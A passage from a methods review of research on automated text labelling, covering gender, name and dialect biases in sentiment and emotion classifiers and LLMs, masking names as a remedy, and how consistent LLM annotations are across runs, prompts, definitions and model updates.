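The LLMs did better because they found more of the emotions the authors selected. When they assigned an emotion to a post, they were right no more often than the readers who resembled the author. The low scores understate how well everyone did, since someone who chooses "annoyance" when the author chose "anger" has largely understood the post. Still, a company that treated the readers' labels as correct would have penalised the LLMs for agreeing with the author in some cases where the readers did not.

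*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* reports that annotators are less accurate when their cognitive or emotional strengths don't suit the material they are labelling, and that classifiers trained on their labels then perform worse.

Kandala and Hoemann (2025), in *LLMs vs. Traditional Sentiment Tools in Psychology*, found that three small LLMs adapted for Dutch did not accurately predict how people felt from what they wrote. The study used about 25,000 short texts by 102 Dutch speakers, who described what was happening to them and rated how good or bad they felt on a scale from −50 to 50.

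Speech models trained on listeners' labels can also misjudge what speakers feel. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, tested such models against speakers' reports of their own emotions. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, the models scored about 0.3 for how pleasant the emotion was and about 0 for how calm or excited the speaker felt. Their pleasantness scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people talked about something personally important.

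### Emotions that classifiers miss in men's posts

The labels people give their own writing can also show whether a classifier makes more errors about some people than about others. The largest study of this kind, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026), uses posts from TalkLife, a social network where users share emotional experiences and tag each post with their mood. The researchers chose 16 of the 64 mood tags, such as "lonely", "furious" and "excited", and grouped them into five emotions and then into positive and negative. After removing posts that were too short or too long, they had 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people who had given their gender as male or female.

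Earlier research suggested opposite predictions. Programs often do worse on data about women, who tend to be underrepresented in training data. But psychologists have found that women express emotions more openly and that men report more difficulty describing their feelings, which could make men's posts harder to label. Smirnov and colleagues registered their hypotheses and most of their analysis in advance, so they couldn't choose the tests that gave the most striking result.

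They applied three word lists, six trained classifiers and nine LLMs, and converted all the labels to positive, negative or neutral. They counted two kinds of error. A valence error is a positive label on a post whose author chose a negative tag, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral label on a post with an emotional tag. Each error rate excludes posts with the other kind of error. If a program labels a third of the sad posts negative, a third neutral and a third positive, both rates are 50%, although it mislabels two thirds of those posts.

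The table shows how often valence errors by the word lists and trained classifiers were significantly more common for men. For example, nine programs and 16 mood tags give 144 comparisons.

| Level of comparison | Comparisons | Significantly more errors for men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative posts | 18 | 18 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 |
| 16 mood tags | 144 | 115 |

The error rate was not significantly higher for women in any of these comparisons. All nine LLMs also made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. However, the LLM analysis was not part of the registered plan, and the researchers describe it as exploratory. To protect users' privacy, they ran only downloadable LLMs, none with more than 30 billion parameters. They also used a single prompt. The gap may be smaller, larger or absent in larger commercial models. The study covers only English and two genders, and people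 on a site for sharing emotions may write differently from people elsewhere.

Smirnov and colleagues suspected that the problem began with human annotators, who might misread men's posts and pass their errors on to classifiers. Only the people who wrote the TalkLife posts had labelled them, so the researchers turned to a second dataset of 1,001 descriptions of events by people who had been given an emotion to write about. Five readers saw each description without the emotion word and chose from seven emotions. They were wrong 27.8% of the time about men's descriptions and 23.6% of the time about women's.

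Taking a majority vote of the five readers' labels for each sentence lowered the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2%, but widened the gap from 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points. The evidence for a gap is weaker for the readers than for the programs. The first comparison treats the five labels for each sentence as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. With the majority labels, the difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

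If the gap is real, comparing a classifier with human readers would not reveal it. A classifier that matched the readers' majority label on every description would score perfectly in that comparison but still mislabel 23.4% of men's descriptions and 18.2% of women's.

The readers' errors don't prove that annotators caused the classifiers' errors. The word lists, which don't learn from labelled posts, had the same gap on TalkLife. A simpler explanation is that men's posts contain fewer explicit signs of emotion, so both people and programs have less evidence to use. No program was told the author's gender, so the cause has to be in what men and women wrote or in how they chose their tags.

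Some labels counted as errors may be correct for the text, such as a positive label on a joke that a lonely man posted. A mental health service that used these labels to decide whom to contact would still overlook more men than women in distress.

### How much the gap can distort a comparison

Smirnov and colleagues also calculated how large a false difference between groups such errors could create. Suppose that a share f of women's posts and the same share of men's posts express sadness. A program misses a share e of the women's sad posts and a larger share, e + d, of the men's. It therefore detects sadness in f(1 − e) of women's posts and f(1 − e − d) of men's. Dividing the first by the second cancels f, which leaves the bias attribution factor:

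bias attribution factor = (1 − e) ÷ (1 − e − d) − 1

If a program misses 30% of women's sad posts and 35% of men's, it detects 70% and 65% of them. Women would then seem to express sadness about 7.7% more often than men (0.70 ÷ 0.65 − 1), even if there were no difference.

The factor was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of program and mood tag, and reached about 50% in the worst cases. Averaged across programs, it was 23.7% for "excited", 16.6% for "furious" and 15.5% for "lonely", but 5.3% for "angry" and 3.8% for "annoyed". For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite earlier research in which sadness on social media in the United States rose by 40% after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died, and anxiety in Spain rose by 20% after the election of a prime minister.

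A change in who is posting could be mistaken for a change in mood, but the effect would usually be smaller than the formula suggests, because the formula compares an all-female group with an all-male one and most groups are mixed. Suppose the share of posts written by women rises from 40% to 60%, with the same error rates as before. The program's detection rate for sad posts rises from 67% to 68%, so sadness appears to increase by only 1.5%. For "excited", with its average factor of 23.7%, the same shift would produce an apparent increase of about 4.3%. The bias is therefore a greater danger when researchers compare separate communities, such as a forum for new mothers and one for military veterans, than when they follow a large platform from week to week.

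The formula also counts only the emotional posts that a program misses. A program may wrongly detect sadness in other posts, and if it does so more often for one gender, the false difference could be larger or smaller than the factor suggests.

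## Names, groups and dialects as cues

A single word can shift a label even if it adds nothing to what the text expresses. "Horror" can count against a film review, and "daughter" can lead a classifier to rate a tweet as slightly more cheerful if most of the tweets about daughters in its training data are cheerful. Many classifiers also start from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed for each word from the words that usually surround it. A name that often appears in crime reports therefore gets an embedding close to those of crime-related words. LLMs learn such associations from far more text. A substitution test measures how much such an association affects the label.

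### Gender and race in 219 sentiment systems

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, tested systems that fifty teams had entered in a competition to score tweets from 0 to 1 for anger, fear, joy, sadness or overall positivity. Along with the ordinary test tweets, the teams received 8,640 short sentences and learned their purpose only afterwards. The sentences came from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]". The [person] slot held either a first name common among African Americans or European Americans, or a phrase for a relative or other figure, such as "my mother" or "my father".

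A system unaffected by the gender or race of the person in a sentence would give both versions the same score. Of the 219 entries, 167 (76%) scored one gender consistently higher, and 186 (85%) scored one race consistently higher. The table shows how many systems scored each group higher.

| Score | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
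|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Positivity | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

Most systems associated African American names with negative emotions and European American names with positive ones, but the gaps were small. In the systems that consistently scored one group higher, the average difference was no more than 0.03, and the largest difference for any pair of sentences was 0.34.

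A gap of 0.03 will rarely change how anyone reads a single tweet, but it matters more in large samples. If scores for individual tweets have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a researcher compares 100 tweets about women with 100 about men, chance typically produces a difference of about 0.03, enough to hide the bias. With 10,000 tweets in each group, chance produces a difference of about 0.003, so the bias looks like a clear finding.

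Systems with no consistent lean were not necessarily better. Most of them did poorly on the ordinary tweets. Changing the person's gender moved these systems' emotion scores by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, more than it did for the systems that leaned. They passed the test because the changes went in both directions and cancelled out.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested a simple classifier trained only on the words in the competition's labelled tweets. It was slightly biased too, so the labelled tweets contained some bias. But its racial bias was tiny and mostly in the opposite direction to the common pattern in the table. It gave sentences with European American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and lower scores for positivity. The common pattern therefore probably came from the other resources that many teams used, such as word embeddings, although Kiritchenko and Mohammad did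 not test these separately.

### Tracing a bias to its training texts

Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024), in *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, could trace a bias further because they had built the classifier themselves. Twenty psychology students labelled 10,000 Polish social media texts, most of them political, with five students labelling each text. A neural network trained on these labels scored each text's positivity from 0 to 100, and its scores correlated with the annotators' at 0.87.

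The researchers then gave the classifier the names of 24 well-known politicians with no other text. The scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6, and party membership explained about half of the variation. Politicians from United Right, the right-wing coalition then in power, scored lowest. The table shows how many points higher the other parties' politicians scored, after adjusting for gender. It leaves out two politicians whom the training texts never mentioned.

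| Party | Original classifier | Classifier trained without texts naming the politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Confederation (right to far right) | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| New Left (left) | 3.0 | 0.8 |

For the last column, the researchers removed 459 texts that named the politicians, less than 6% of the training set, and retrained the classifier. All the gaps shrank. The remaining pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), but with only 22 politicians the test could easily miss a real difference. Some bias may also have remained in texts about people who weren't on the list, such as former president Lech Kaczyński, whose twin brother Jarosław was on it.

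Much of the bias therefore came from those 459 texts, but it is less clear that the annotators introduced it. Plisiecki and colleagues think the annotators rated texts higher or lower depending on which politician was mentioned, although the instructions asked them to judge the emotion in the text. The texts about the ruling coalition may instead have been more negative. The researchers reject this explanation because the average label of the texts that named a politician was a poor predictor of the score for the name. However, the same annotators produced those labels, so if they had marked down the coalition's politicians, the average label should have reflected that too. The result therefore counts somewhat against both explanations.

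The annotators' own politics match the bias only loosely. Fifteen of them later answered two political questions. All agreed that gay people should be free to live as they choose, but they were split on reducing income differences. Confederation's politicians scored higher than New Left's, the opposite of what one would expect from socially progressive annotators. Hostility to the government would fit the pattern better, but the questionnaire did not cover it.

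Names also seem to affect a classifier's scores most when the rest of the text contains few other cues. The politicians' scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points when their names appeared in neutral sentences, but only 1.3 in political sentences, which contained words like "support" and "against". Kiritchenko and Mohammad similarly found slightly larger gender gaps in sentences without emotion words.

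Plisiecki and colleagues do not recommend removing texts as a general remedy, partly because annotators may also be biased about abstract ideas, which are harder to search for than surnames. They suggest word lists as a politically neutral alternative, although these are considerably less accurate. Politicians' names can't affect the scores from a list that doesn't contain them. But a party that talks a lot about crime or illness can still get a more negative score, just as mining companies did on the Harvard list for using the word "mine".

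### Politicians, countries and companies in LLM labels

Researchers usually can't retrain a prompted LLM without some of its training texts, so they compare its answers for different names. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) did this with 1.9 billion data points. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies into template sentences for 12 labelling tasks, with about 1,000 templates per task. They tested 16 LLMs on the resulting sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, using four versions of the prompt.

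GPT-5.1 wrote the templates so that the sentence alone would determine the correct label. In one template, a country circulates a policy plan, but its funding claims fail when partners check them. The correct label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

Each label has a value, such as 2 for "credible" and 1 for "not credible". The LLM's probabilities for the labels give the sentence an average value, which the researchers standardise:

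bias score = (value with this name − average value across all names) ÷ standard deviation across all names

They then average the scores over all the templates. Suppose a sentence gets a value of 1.10 with Sweden, while the average for all countries is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.02. Sweden's score for that sentence is then +2. But the probability of "credible" is 10%, compared with an average of 6%, and the label is "not credible" either way. Standardising makes different tasks comparable, but it discards the size of the effect. A high average score shows that the LLM consistently favours a name, but not how many labels would change.

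| | Most favoured | Least favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | Jacinda Ardern (+0.55), Alexei Navalny (+0.50) | Donald Trump (−0.87), Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63) |
| Countries and territories | Sweden (+0.62), Denmark (+0.60) | North Korea (−1.26), Gaza Strip (−1.01) |
| Companies | Google (+0.82), Microsoft (+0.69) | PDVSA (−0.59), Zimbabwe Defence Industries (−0.54) |

Politicians from the centre to the left averaged +0.040, while those on the right and far right averaged −0.052. Women scored higher than men. Western countries averaged +0.277, compared with −0.053 for the Global South, and companies showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Prompts in Chinese or Russian did not reverse these patterns, and Chinese names even scored lower in Chinese than in English.

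The direction of a bias could depend on the task. Far-right politicians scored slightly higher than others when the LLMs rated leadership. Israel's average was positive in three tasks, but −0.427 when the LLMs judged how serious a breach of international law was. An LLM that seems fair to a country in one task may therefore be unfair to it in another.

Elbouanani and colleagues report that larger models were more biased than smaller ones, with an average score of 0.105 against 0.076, ignoring the sign. Instruction tuning, which is additional training to follow requests, lowered the average from 0.432 to 0.346. The effect size was 0.086, and the researchers treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. Both results also depend on the standardised score, so a larger model may score as more biased because it favours the same names more consistently, without changing any more labels.

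### Small effects of names, large effects of dialect

Törnberg used a measure that is easier to interpret, the change in how often an LLM answers yes. He inserted 200 first names into 211 short introductions, such as one for a person who enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine. He then asked 19 LLMs 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, lazy or hireable. In a second experiment, he rewrote 15 introductions and 20 angry or confrontational messages from standard English into AAVE, using documented features of its grammar. The table shows the average change in yes answers, in percentage points.

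| Question | Black name instead of white name | AAVE instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |

The effects of names were mostly a few points or less, and only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and ethnic group were statistically significant. Still, the models tended to differ in the same direction. Of the 19 models, 17 rated people with Asian names as more intelligent, by an average of 4.3 points, and 18 rated them as less sociable, by 4.0 points. Eighteen also rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but only by 1.2 points. This much agreement is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results, because the models read the same introductions and had probably learned from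 similar text.

Some results went against stereotypes. For example, 18 models rated people with Arab names as less angry than people with white names.

The dialect gaps were much larger, but not all of them are clearly errors. Törnberg argues that nothing about AAVE as a language justifies rating it as less professional. That is true of its grammar, but "professional tone" often refers to a social convention, and human annotators who followed it might give many of the same answers. The other gaps are harder to defend. On average, the LLMs were 17.9 points less likely to call the writer intelligent when the text was in AAVE. Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme case, associated the writer with prison for none of the standard English texts but 22% of the AAVE ones. The most relevant result for content moderation is that AAVE raised toxicity labels by 9.1 points, a bias in the same direction as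 the one Sap and colleagues found in trained classifiers in 2019.

All 19 models rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 7.6 points for Arab names and 3.1 for Black names. Seventeen also favoured Asian names, while Hispanic names made almost no difference. But when the texts were in African American Vernacular English, all 19 rated the writer as less hireable.

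Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check. Anyone can replace "Emily" with "Lakisha" in a job application and compare the answers, so developers may have trained their models too hard against discrimination by name in hiring. Dialect bias is harder to test for, and they may have left it mostly uncorrected. An audit that covered only names and hiring would suggest that these models have no bias against Black applicants.

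Earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues supports this explanation. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that Hofmann's team found that LLMs associated AAVE with very negative adjectives but described African Americans more favourably when the prompt named their race. Training on human feedback widened this difference.

Abdullah and Orji used a similar method to compare four varieties of English in ten LLMs. They measured the probability each LLM assigned to adjectives such as "reliable" or "messy" for a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than standard American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became closer. This suggests that a dialect's prestige matters as well as its speakers'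 ethnicity. However, the study measured associations rather than labels. An LLM also wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

Evidence from German seems to point the other way. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) asked ten LLMs, including GPT-5 Mini, to compare two writers, one using a dialect such as Bavarian and the other using standard German. The prompt either showed the same text in both varieties or stated which variety each writer used. The LLMs then assigned adjectives to the writers, or made choices such as which one to send to a job stall for psychiatrists and which to one for farmworkers. All ten were biased against dialect speakers, and naming the dialect increased the bias more than showing text written in it.

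Naming the dialect did not reduce the bias, which suggests that training did not remove bias against every group a prompt names openly. Developers may have concentrated on groups they expected auditors to check, such as racial minorities in the United States, and may never have tested for bias against Bavarians. If so, both sets of results fit Törnberg's explanation. He did not compare the same models before and after tuning, so his explanation remains a plausible guess.

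### How people respond to the same cues

These tests don't show that human annotators would do better. Plisiecki and colleagues describe research by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in which people labelling political texts were more likely to interpret a sentence as supporting immigration if they thought it came from a left-wing party. Names and accents also affect decisions outside research. Abdullah and Orji cite a recent study of landlords in Toronto, who gave positive replies to Black applicants nearly 12 percentage points less often than to white applicants. That gap is larger than any average name effect in Törnberg's study, although replying to a prospective tenant is a different task from labelling a text.

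Giorgi and colleagues compare hate speech labels more directly. When men and other annotators disagreed about a post targeting gay people, for example, the men chose the more hateful label about 87% of the time.

Differences between annotators with and without a trait were statistically significant in 900 of the 1,950 combinations of trait and target (46%). Younger annotators generally marked less hate than older ones. Annotators also had a mild tendency to mark more hate than others did when a post targeted their own group.

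The researchers then had an LLM called Solar label the same posts, telling it to answer as a person with the original annotator's traits. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations (3.3%) now showed a significant difference. In the 36 combinations where both people and Solar showed a bias, the strength and direction of the two biases were almost uncorrelated (−0.105).

The method does not show that Solar was less biased than the people, because it compares personas with each other and not with a correct label. If Solar missed hate against a group equally often under every persona, the comparison would show no bias. Solar was also a small model by current standards, with about 11 billion parameters, and without a persona it matched the human labels only 66% of the time.

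### Objections to substitution tests

Template sentences are artificial, so a bias in them may not appear in ordinary text. Elbouanani and colleagues tested this by inserting names into real sentences from news, tweets, financial texts and fact-checks. Bias scores from the real and artificial sentences mostly correlated above 0.8, although the correlation fell as low as 0.57 for one combination of model and dataset. This is good evidence that LLMs favour much the same names in both kinds of text. Because the scores are standardised, they are weaker evidence of how many labels would change.

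Törnberg's introductions are artificial in a different way, because they contain almost nothing relevant to the questions. An LLM asked whether someone who likes quiet evenings is intelligent, for example, has little to use except the name. The name might have a smaller effect in a longer text with more evidence.

Names can also carry real information. Whether an LLM should use it depends on what the label is meant to measure. If annotators are labelling the sentiment a sentence expresses towards a country, the country's reputation should make no difference. But if they are labelling how risky a company is, a careful analyst would consider what they already know about PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scores may reflect such knowledge instead of unfairness. When the label is about a person, using statistics about their ethnic group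 might make a guess more accurate on average but still be unfair to the individual.

The results are limited evidence about current models because the models tested are older. The systems from 2018 are now mainly of historical interest. Elbouanani and colleagues tested LLMs released between December 2023 and April 2025, none of which were commercial models like GPT or Gemini. Törnberg tested newer commercial models in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but stronger models had replaced these by December.

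The studies offer little sign that the bias disappears as models improve. All 19 models Törnberg tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, marked down AAVE for professional tone. Qwen3 models had only negligibly higher bias scores than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. The size of the bias may well have changed in newer models. Researchers who plan to use one can run a substitution test on it, preferably with their own texts and labels.

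### Masking names

The simplest way to stop a name from wrongly shifting a label is to hide the name. In 2026, Choczyńska tested GPT-4o-mini on Polish economic headlines and found that it consistently gave otherwise identical sentences different sentiment scores depending on the country they mentioned. References to gender and political parties had a much weaker effect. Her remedy is to have the GPT model mask references to countries and nationalities.

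A headline such as "German orders lift Polish factories" would become "Country A's orders lift Country B's factories". The researcher records which country is which, has the LLM label the masked headline, and then restores the names to compare countries. The names can't affect the label because they aren't in the text the LLM is given.

Masking names may reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. When Elbouanani and colleagues replaced names with "X", accuracy did not change significantly. They had found that LLMs were less accurate for the names with the strongest biases, whether positive or negative. North Korea's F1 score, for example, was 0.10 below average. But most names were close to the average, so masking all of them had little effect overall. The templates were also designed to make sense without a name, which real sentences may not. "Critics fear the country will become another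 Venezuela" loses most of its criticism if "X" replaces "Venezuela".

Masking also depends on how well the program finds the references. If it recognises "German" more reliably than "Kyrgyz", some of the bias against less familiar countries will remain. Masking may also leave indirect clues. A headline that mentions the Bundestag is still about Germany without the word "German", and "my husband" reveals something about the writer without naming anyone.

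Dialect is much harder to hide because it runs through the whole text, as do traces of a writer's first language in an essay and whatever made classifiers miss more emotions in men's posts. A program could translate AAVE into standard English before labelling, but the translation might make a joke sound like an insult or soften an insult. An LLM that misinterprets the dialect when labelling would probably also misinterpret it when translating.

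The opposite approach is to tell the annotator about the dialect. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, people rated AAVE tweets as less offensive when they saw each tweet's estimated dialect. This approach may not work for LLMs, since naming a German dialect made the LLMs tested by Bui and colleagues more biased against its speakers.

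## How consistently large language models label text

Tests of an LLM's consistency keep the text the same and change the run, the prompt wording, the model version or the annotator, whereas substitution tests change only a word in the text.

### Repeated runs of the same prompt

Even at a temperature of 0, small differences in how hardware does arithmetic can change an LLM's labels. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites Yuan and colleagues, who found that these differences made accuracy vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano don't offer this setting and run only at temperature 1, according to *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026).

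A temperature of 0 also hides how uncertain the LLM is. If the LLM gives "positive" a probability of 51%, it outputs "positive" every time, just as it would at 99%. Messing adds that when a model writes out its reasoning first, always choosing the most likely token can commit it to an early step that leads to an atypical answer.

Running a model repeatedly at a higher temperature reveals how uncertain its labels are. Nakamura and colleagues had seven downloadable LLMs label every text in their 14 political science tasks ten times at temperature 1. The table shows the share of texts whose label changed at least once for five of these models.

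| Model | Texts on which three people agreed | Texts on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |

A label is more likely to change at least once in ten runs than between two. If a text gets the same label 95% of the time, ten runs will include at least one exception 40% of the time, but any two runs will differ only 9.5% of the time. The 40.6% for GPT-OSS therefore implies that two runs would differ on roughly 10% to 20% of those texts, depending on how evenly the instability is spread. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, people changed their own label on 26% of texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different and the people had waited two weeks, but even a fairly unstable LLM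 seems to repeat its own labels more often than a person does.

The unstable labels from GPT-OSS, Llama and Qwen2.5 14B were concentrated on texts that people also disagreed about, so repeated runs can help a researcher find doubtful texts. This method does not work with a model like Gemma 3, which hardly ever changes its label.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5. When Sonnet 5 redid 182 of its labels with the same prompt, 8.2% changed. The rate was 5.0% for texts about protests and 12.2% for texts about assassinations.

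The researchers sent Sonnet 5 texts in batches of up to 50, which made its labels inconsistent between batches. When it had to decide whether 600 short claims were fake news, one of the prompts led it to label every text in four of the twelve batches "indeterminate" and every text in the other eight "exclude". When the researchers reran one of the four, all 50 labels changed to "exclude". The task was nearly impossible because the definition required facts about the news outlet and the claims were single sentences. Still, someone who looked at only one batch would not have noticed the inconsistency, because all 50 labels were the same.

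### Rewording the prompt

In early results, rewording the instructions led to low agreement between labels. Mamaev and colleagues report that in 2023 Reiss labelled the same texts using ten different instructions, and the average alpha between the resulting sets of labels was 0.43. Liu argues that a prompt is a measuring instrument and needs calibrating, since two researchers who phrase prompts differently could otherwise reach different findings from the same texts.

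Other evidence suggests that wording matters little. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer tried 100 versions of a prompt for rating texts, from 32 words in telegraphic style to 563 words of Shakespearean prose, and the correlations between the measurements barely changed. But a correlation stays the same if a new wording lowers every score by one point, and such a shift would matter to anyone who applies a cut-off or reports an average. The versions also changed only the text around the task, not the decisions the model had to make.

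The effect of a prompt's wording also depends on the text. Nakamura and colleagues split their prompt into six components, such as the classification rules and an instruction to play a role, and included or omitted each one to make 64 prompts. On the tasks where people agreed more, GPT-OSS gave different labels under two randomly chosen prompts for about 4% of the texts on which all three people agreed and about 17% of the rest. Most of the other models showed the same pattern. Including explicit classification rules helped most, raising average agreement with people by about 3 percentage points, while assigning a role raised it by about 1 point.

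Guides to prompting often recommend assigning a role, asking for step-by-step reasoning or adding labelled examples. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested all three with six open-weight LLMs, which anyone can download and run. The models performed four tasks:

- rating speakers' approval of proposals in meetings of EU finance ministers
- judging how near or distant speeches in the European Parliament made the effects of climate change seem
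- labelling the tone of economic news
- sorting New Zealand parliamentary speeches by topic

A different model did best on each task. On the climate task, telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its F1 score from 0.57 to 0.23, while asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 0.64. But step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek R1's score on economic news from 0.71 to 0.47. Averaged across models, both techniques had almost no effect. Labelled examples raised DeepSeek R1's score on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68 but lowered GPT-OSS's average score by about 0.04. The models ran at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences, though it is unlikely to explain Llama 3.1's fall from 0.57 to 0.23.

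Assigning an LLM a role can also bias its labels. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) had 17 older LLMs label online comments in Bangla while playing an annotator with a stated identity. Changing "journalist" to "not journalist" changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels 31.45% of the time. For Qwen 2.5 7B, changing "female" to "not female" changed the labels only 0.86% of the time.

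Hasan and colleagues count any such change as bias. That seems too strict, because men and women do label some posts differently, and assigning an identity in the prompt is arguably a request for that difference. But it's hard to defend changing almost a third of the labels because the prompt says the annotator is a journalist. Qwen's labels were stable but poor, with an F1 score only a little above 41%.

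### Changing the definition

A consistent annotator should apply the same labels when the instructions are reworded, but adjust them when a definition changes. An LLM that labeled text using the meaning of "protest" it learned in training, whatever the codebook said, would be very stable, but its labels would be useless to a researcher who had defined the word differently.

To separate the two effects, Mamaev and colleagues collected 25 published definitions of six concepts. They had Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 label the same texts using each definition and paraphrases of some definitions. The table shows the range across the three models, but omits fake news because the batch problem distorts its figures.

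| Concept | Labels changed by a paraphrase | Labels changed by a different definition |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 5.6–12.0% | 39.5–47.1% |
| Assassination | 11.7–15.2% | 40.3–53.7% |
| Terrorism | 10.9–13.9% | 22.1–41.1% |
| Climate contrarianism | 7.6–11.8% | 19.9–30.4% |
| Hate speech | 1.4–2.2% | 2.9–5.0% |

Some of the changes in the first column would occur even if the wording stayed the same. Paraphrasing the prompt changed 12.1% of Sonnet 5's labels for assassinations, while repeating it word for word changed 12.2%.

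The definition of protest affected the labels more than the choice of model did. In one text, dozens of nurses picketed a hospital at the start of a strike. All three models counted this as a protest under the 2021 rules of the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, but not under its 2024 rules, which exclude strikes. Across five definitions, the share of texts that Gemma 4 labeled as protests ranged from 9.1% to 68.6%.

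These figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary news, because the researchers deliberately included borderline protests and assassinations. No model labelled more than 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change, and the figures for hate speech would be low even if the models followed each definition.

One pair of definitions allows a consistency check without human labels. The first covers attempted and successful assassinations and the second covers only successful ones, so any text that meets the second must also meet the first. Depending on the model, between 4.5% and 9.6% of the texts it accepted under the narrower definition got a different label under the broader one. The models had correctly answered at least 48 of 50 questions about the protest and assassination rules, so they could evidently state the rules but did not always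 apply them.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, are more doubtful that LLMs follow the definitions they receive. They summarise their paper *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), which tested nine LLMs on five toxicity datasets, each with its own definition. A message such as "you are awful at this" might be toxic in an online game but wouldn't be hate speech, because it doesn't target a group. They asked each LLM to define the concept in its own words and compared the answer with the dataset's definition. The closer the two were, the more accurately the model tended to label. Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made without them, and rarely corrected those a model was most confident about.

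The 34.8% figure is hard to interpret. Careful people disagree about what is toxic, so some of the "errors" may be labels that another annotator would have accepted, and a better prompt shouldn't change those. The rate also excludes any correct labels that the better prompts made wrong.

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions that were wrong for the task, such as a narrow definition of hate speech for labelling general toxicity. The models followed the narrower definition and flagged fewer texts, but their confidence scores stayed about the same. High confidence is therefore not evidence that the prompt contains the right definition.

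An experiment by He and colleagues, which Mamaev and colleagues describe, helps to reconcile these results. Adding a full codebook to the category names raised the F1 score from 0.457 to 0.633. But when He and colleagues shuffled the names so that each had another category's definition, every method they tried scored below 0.20. LLMs seem to follow a definition that refines the ordinary meaning of a word much better than one that contradicts it. A researcher with an unusual definition of "terrorism" may do better to use a different name for the category.

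### When the model changes

An LLM's labels may also change when the company hosting it updates it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that new default settings or software can also affect labels, even when the researcher's procedure looks the same. Bojić and colleagues found that most LLMs gave stable answers at three different times, but this is weak evidence that their answers will stay stable after the next update.

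Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2026) point out in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* that a research team can train new people to replace its old annotators, but when a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can run it again. They propose choosing an open-weight model in advance as a backup, since researchers can keep a copy of it.

To test a backup, the researcher first has people label a sample of texts, typically 100 to 200. The original model and the backup then label the same sample, and the researcher records whether each label matches the human one. With a single backup, the statistical model is

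log-odds of a match = α₀ + α₁ × B

where B is 1 for the backup and 0 for the original. If α₁ is zero, the two models match the human labels equally often. The calculation allows for the fact that both models labelled the same texts, some of which are harder than others. If the confidence interval for α₁ includes zero, Cheng and colleagues treat the backup as adequate. They tried this on nine tasks from management research. Whenever a closed model did best, at least one open-weight model was not detectably different.

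The test is sensible, but a less accurate backup can still pass it, especially when the sample is small. Suppose that in a sample of 150 texts, 20 are labeled correctly only by the original and 10 only by the backup. The backup is then 6.7 percentage points less accurate, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

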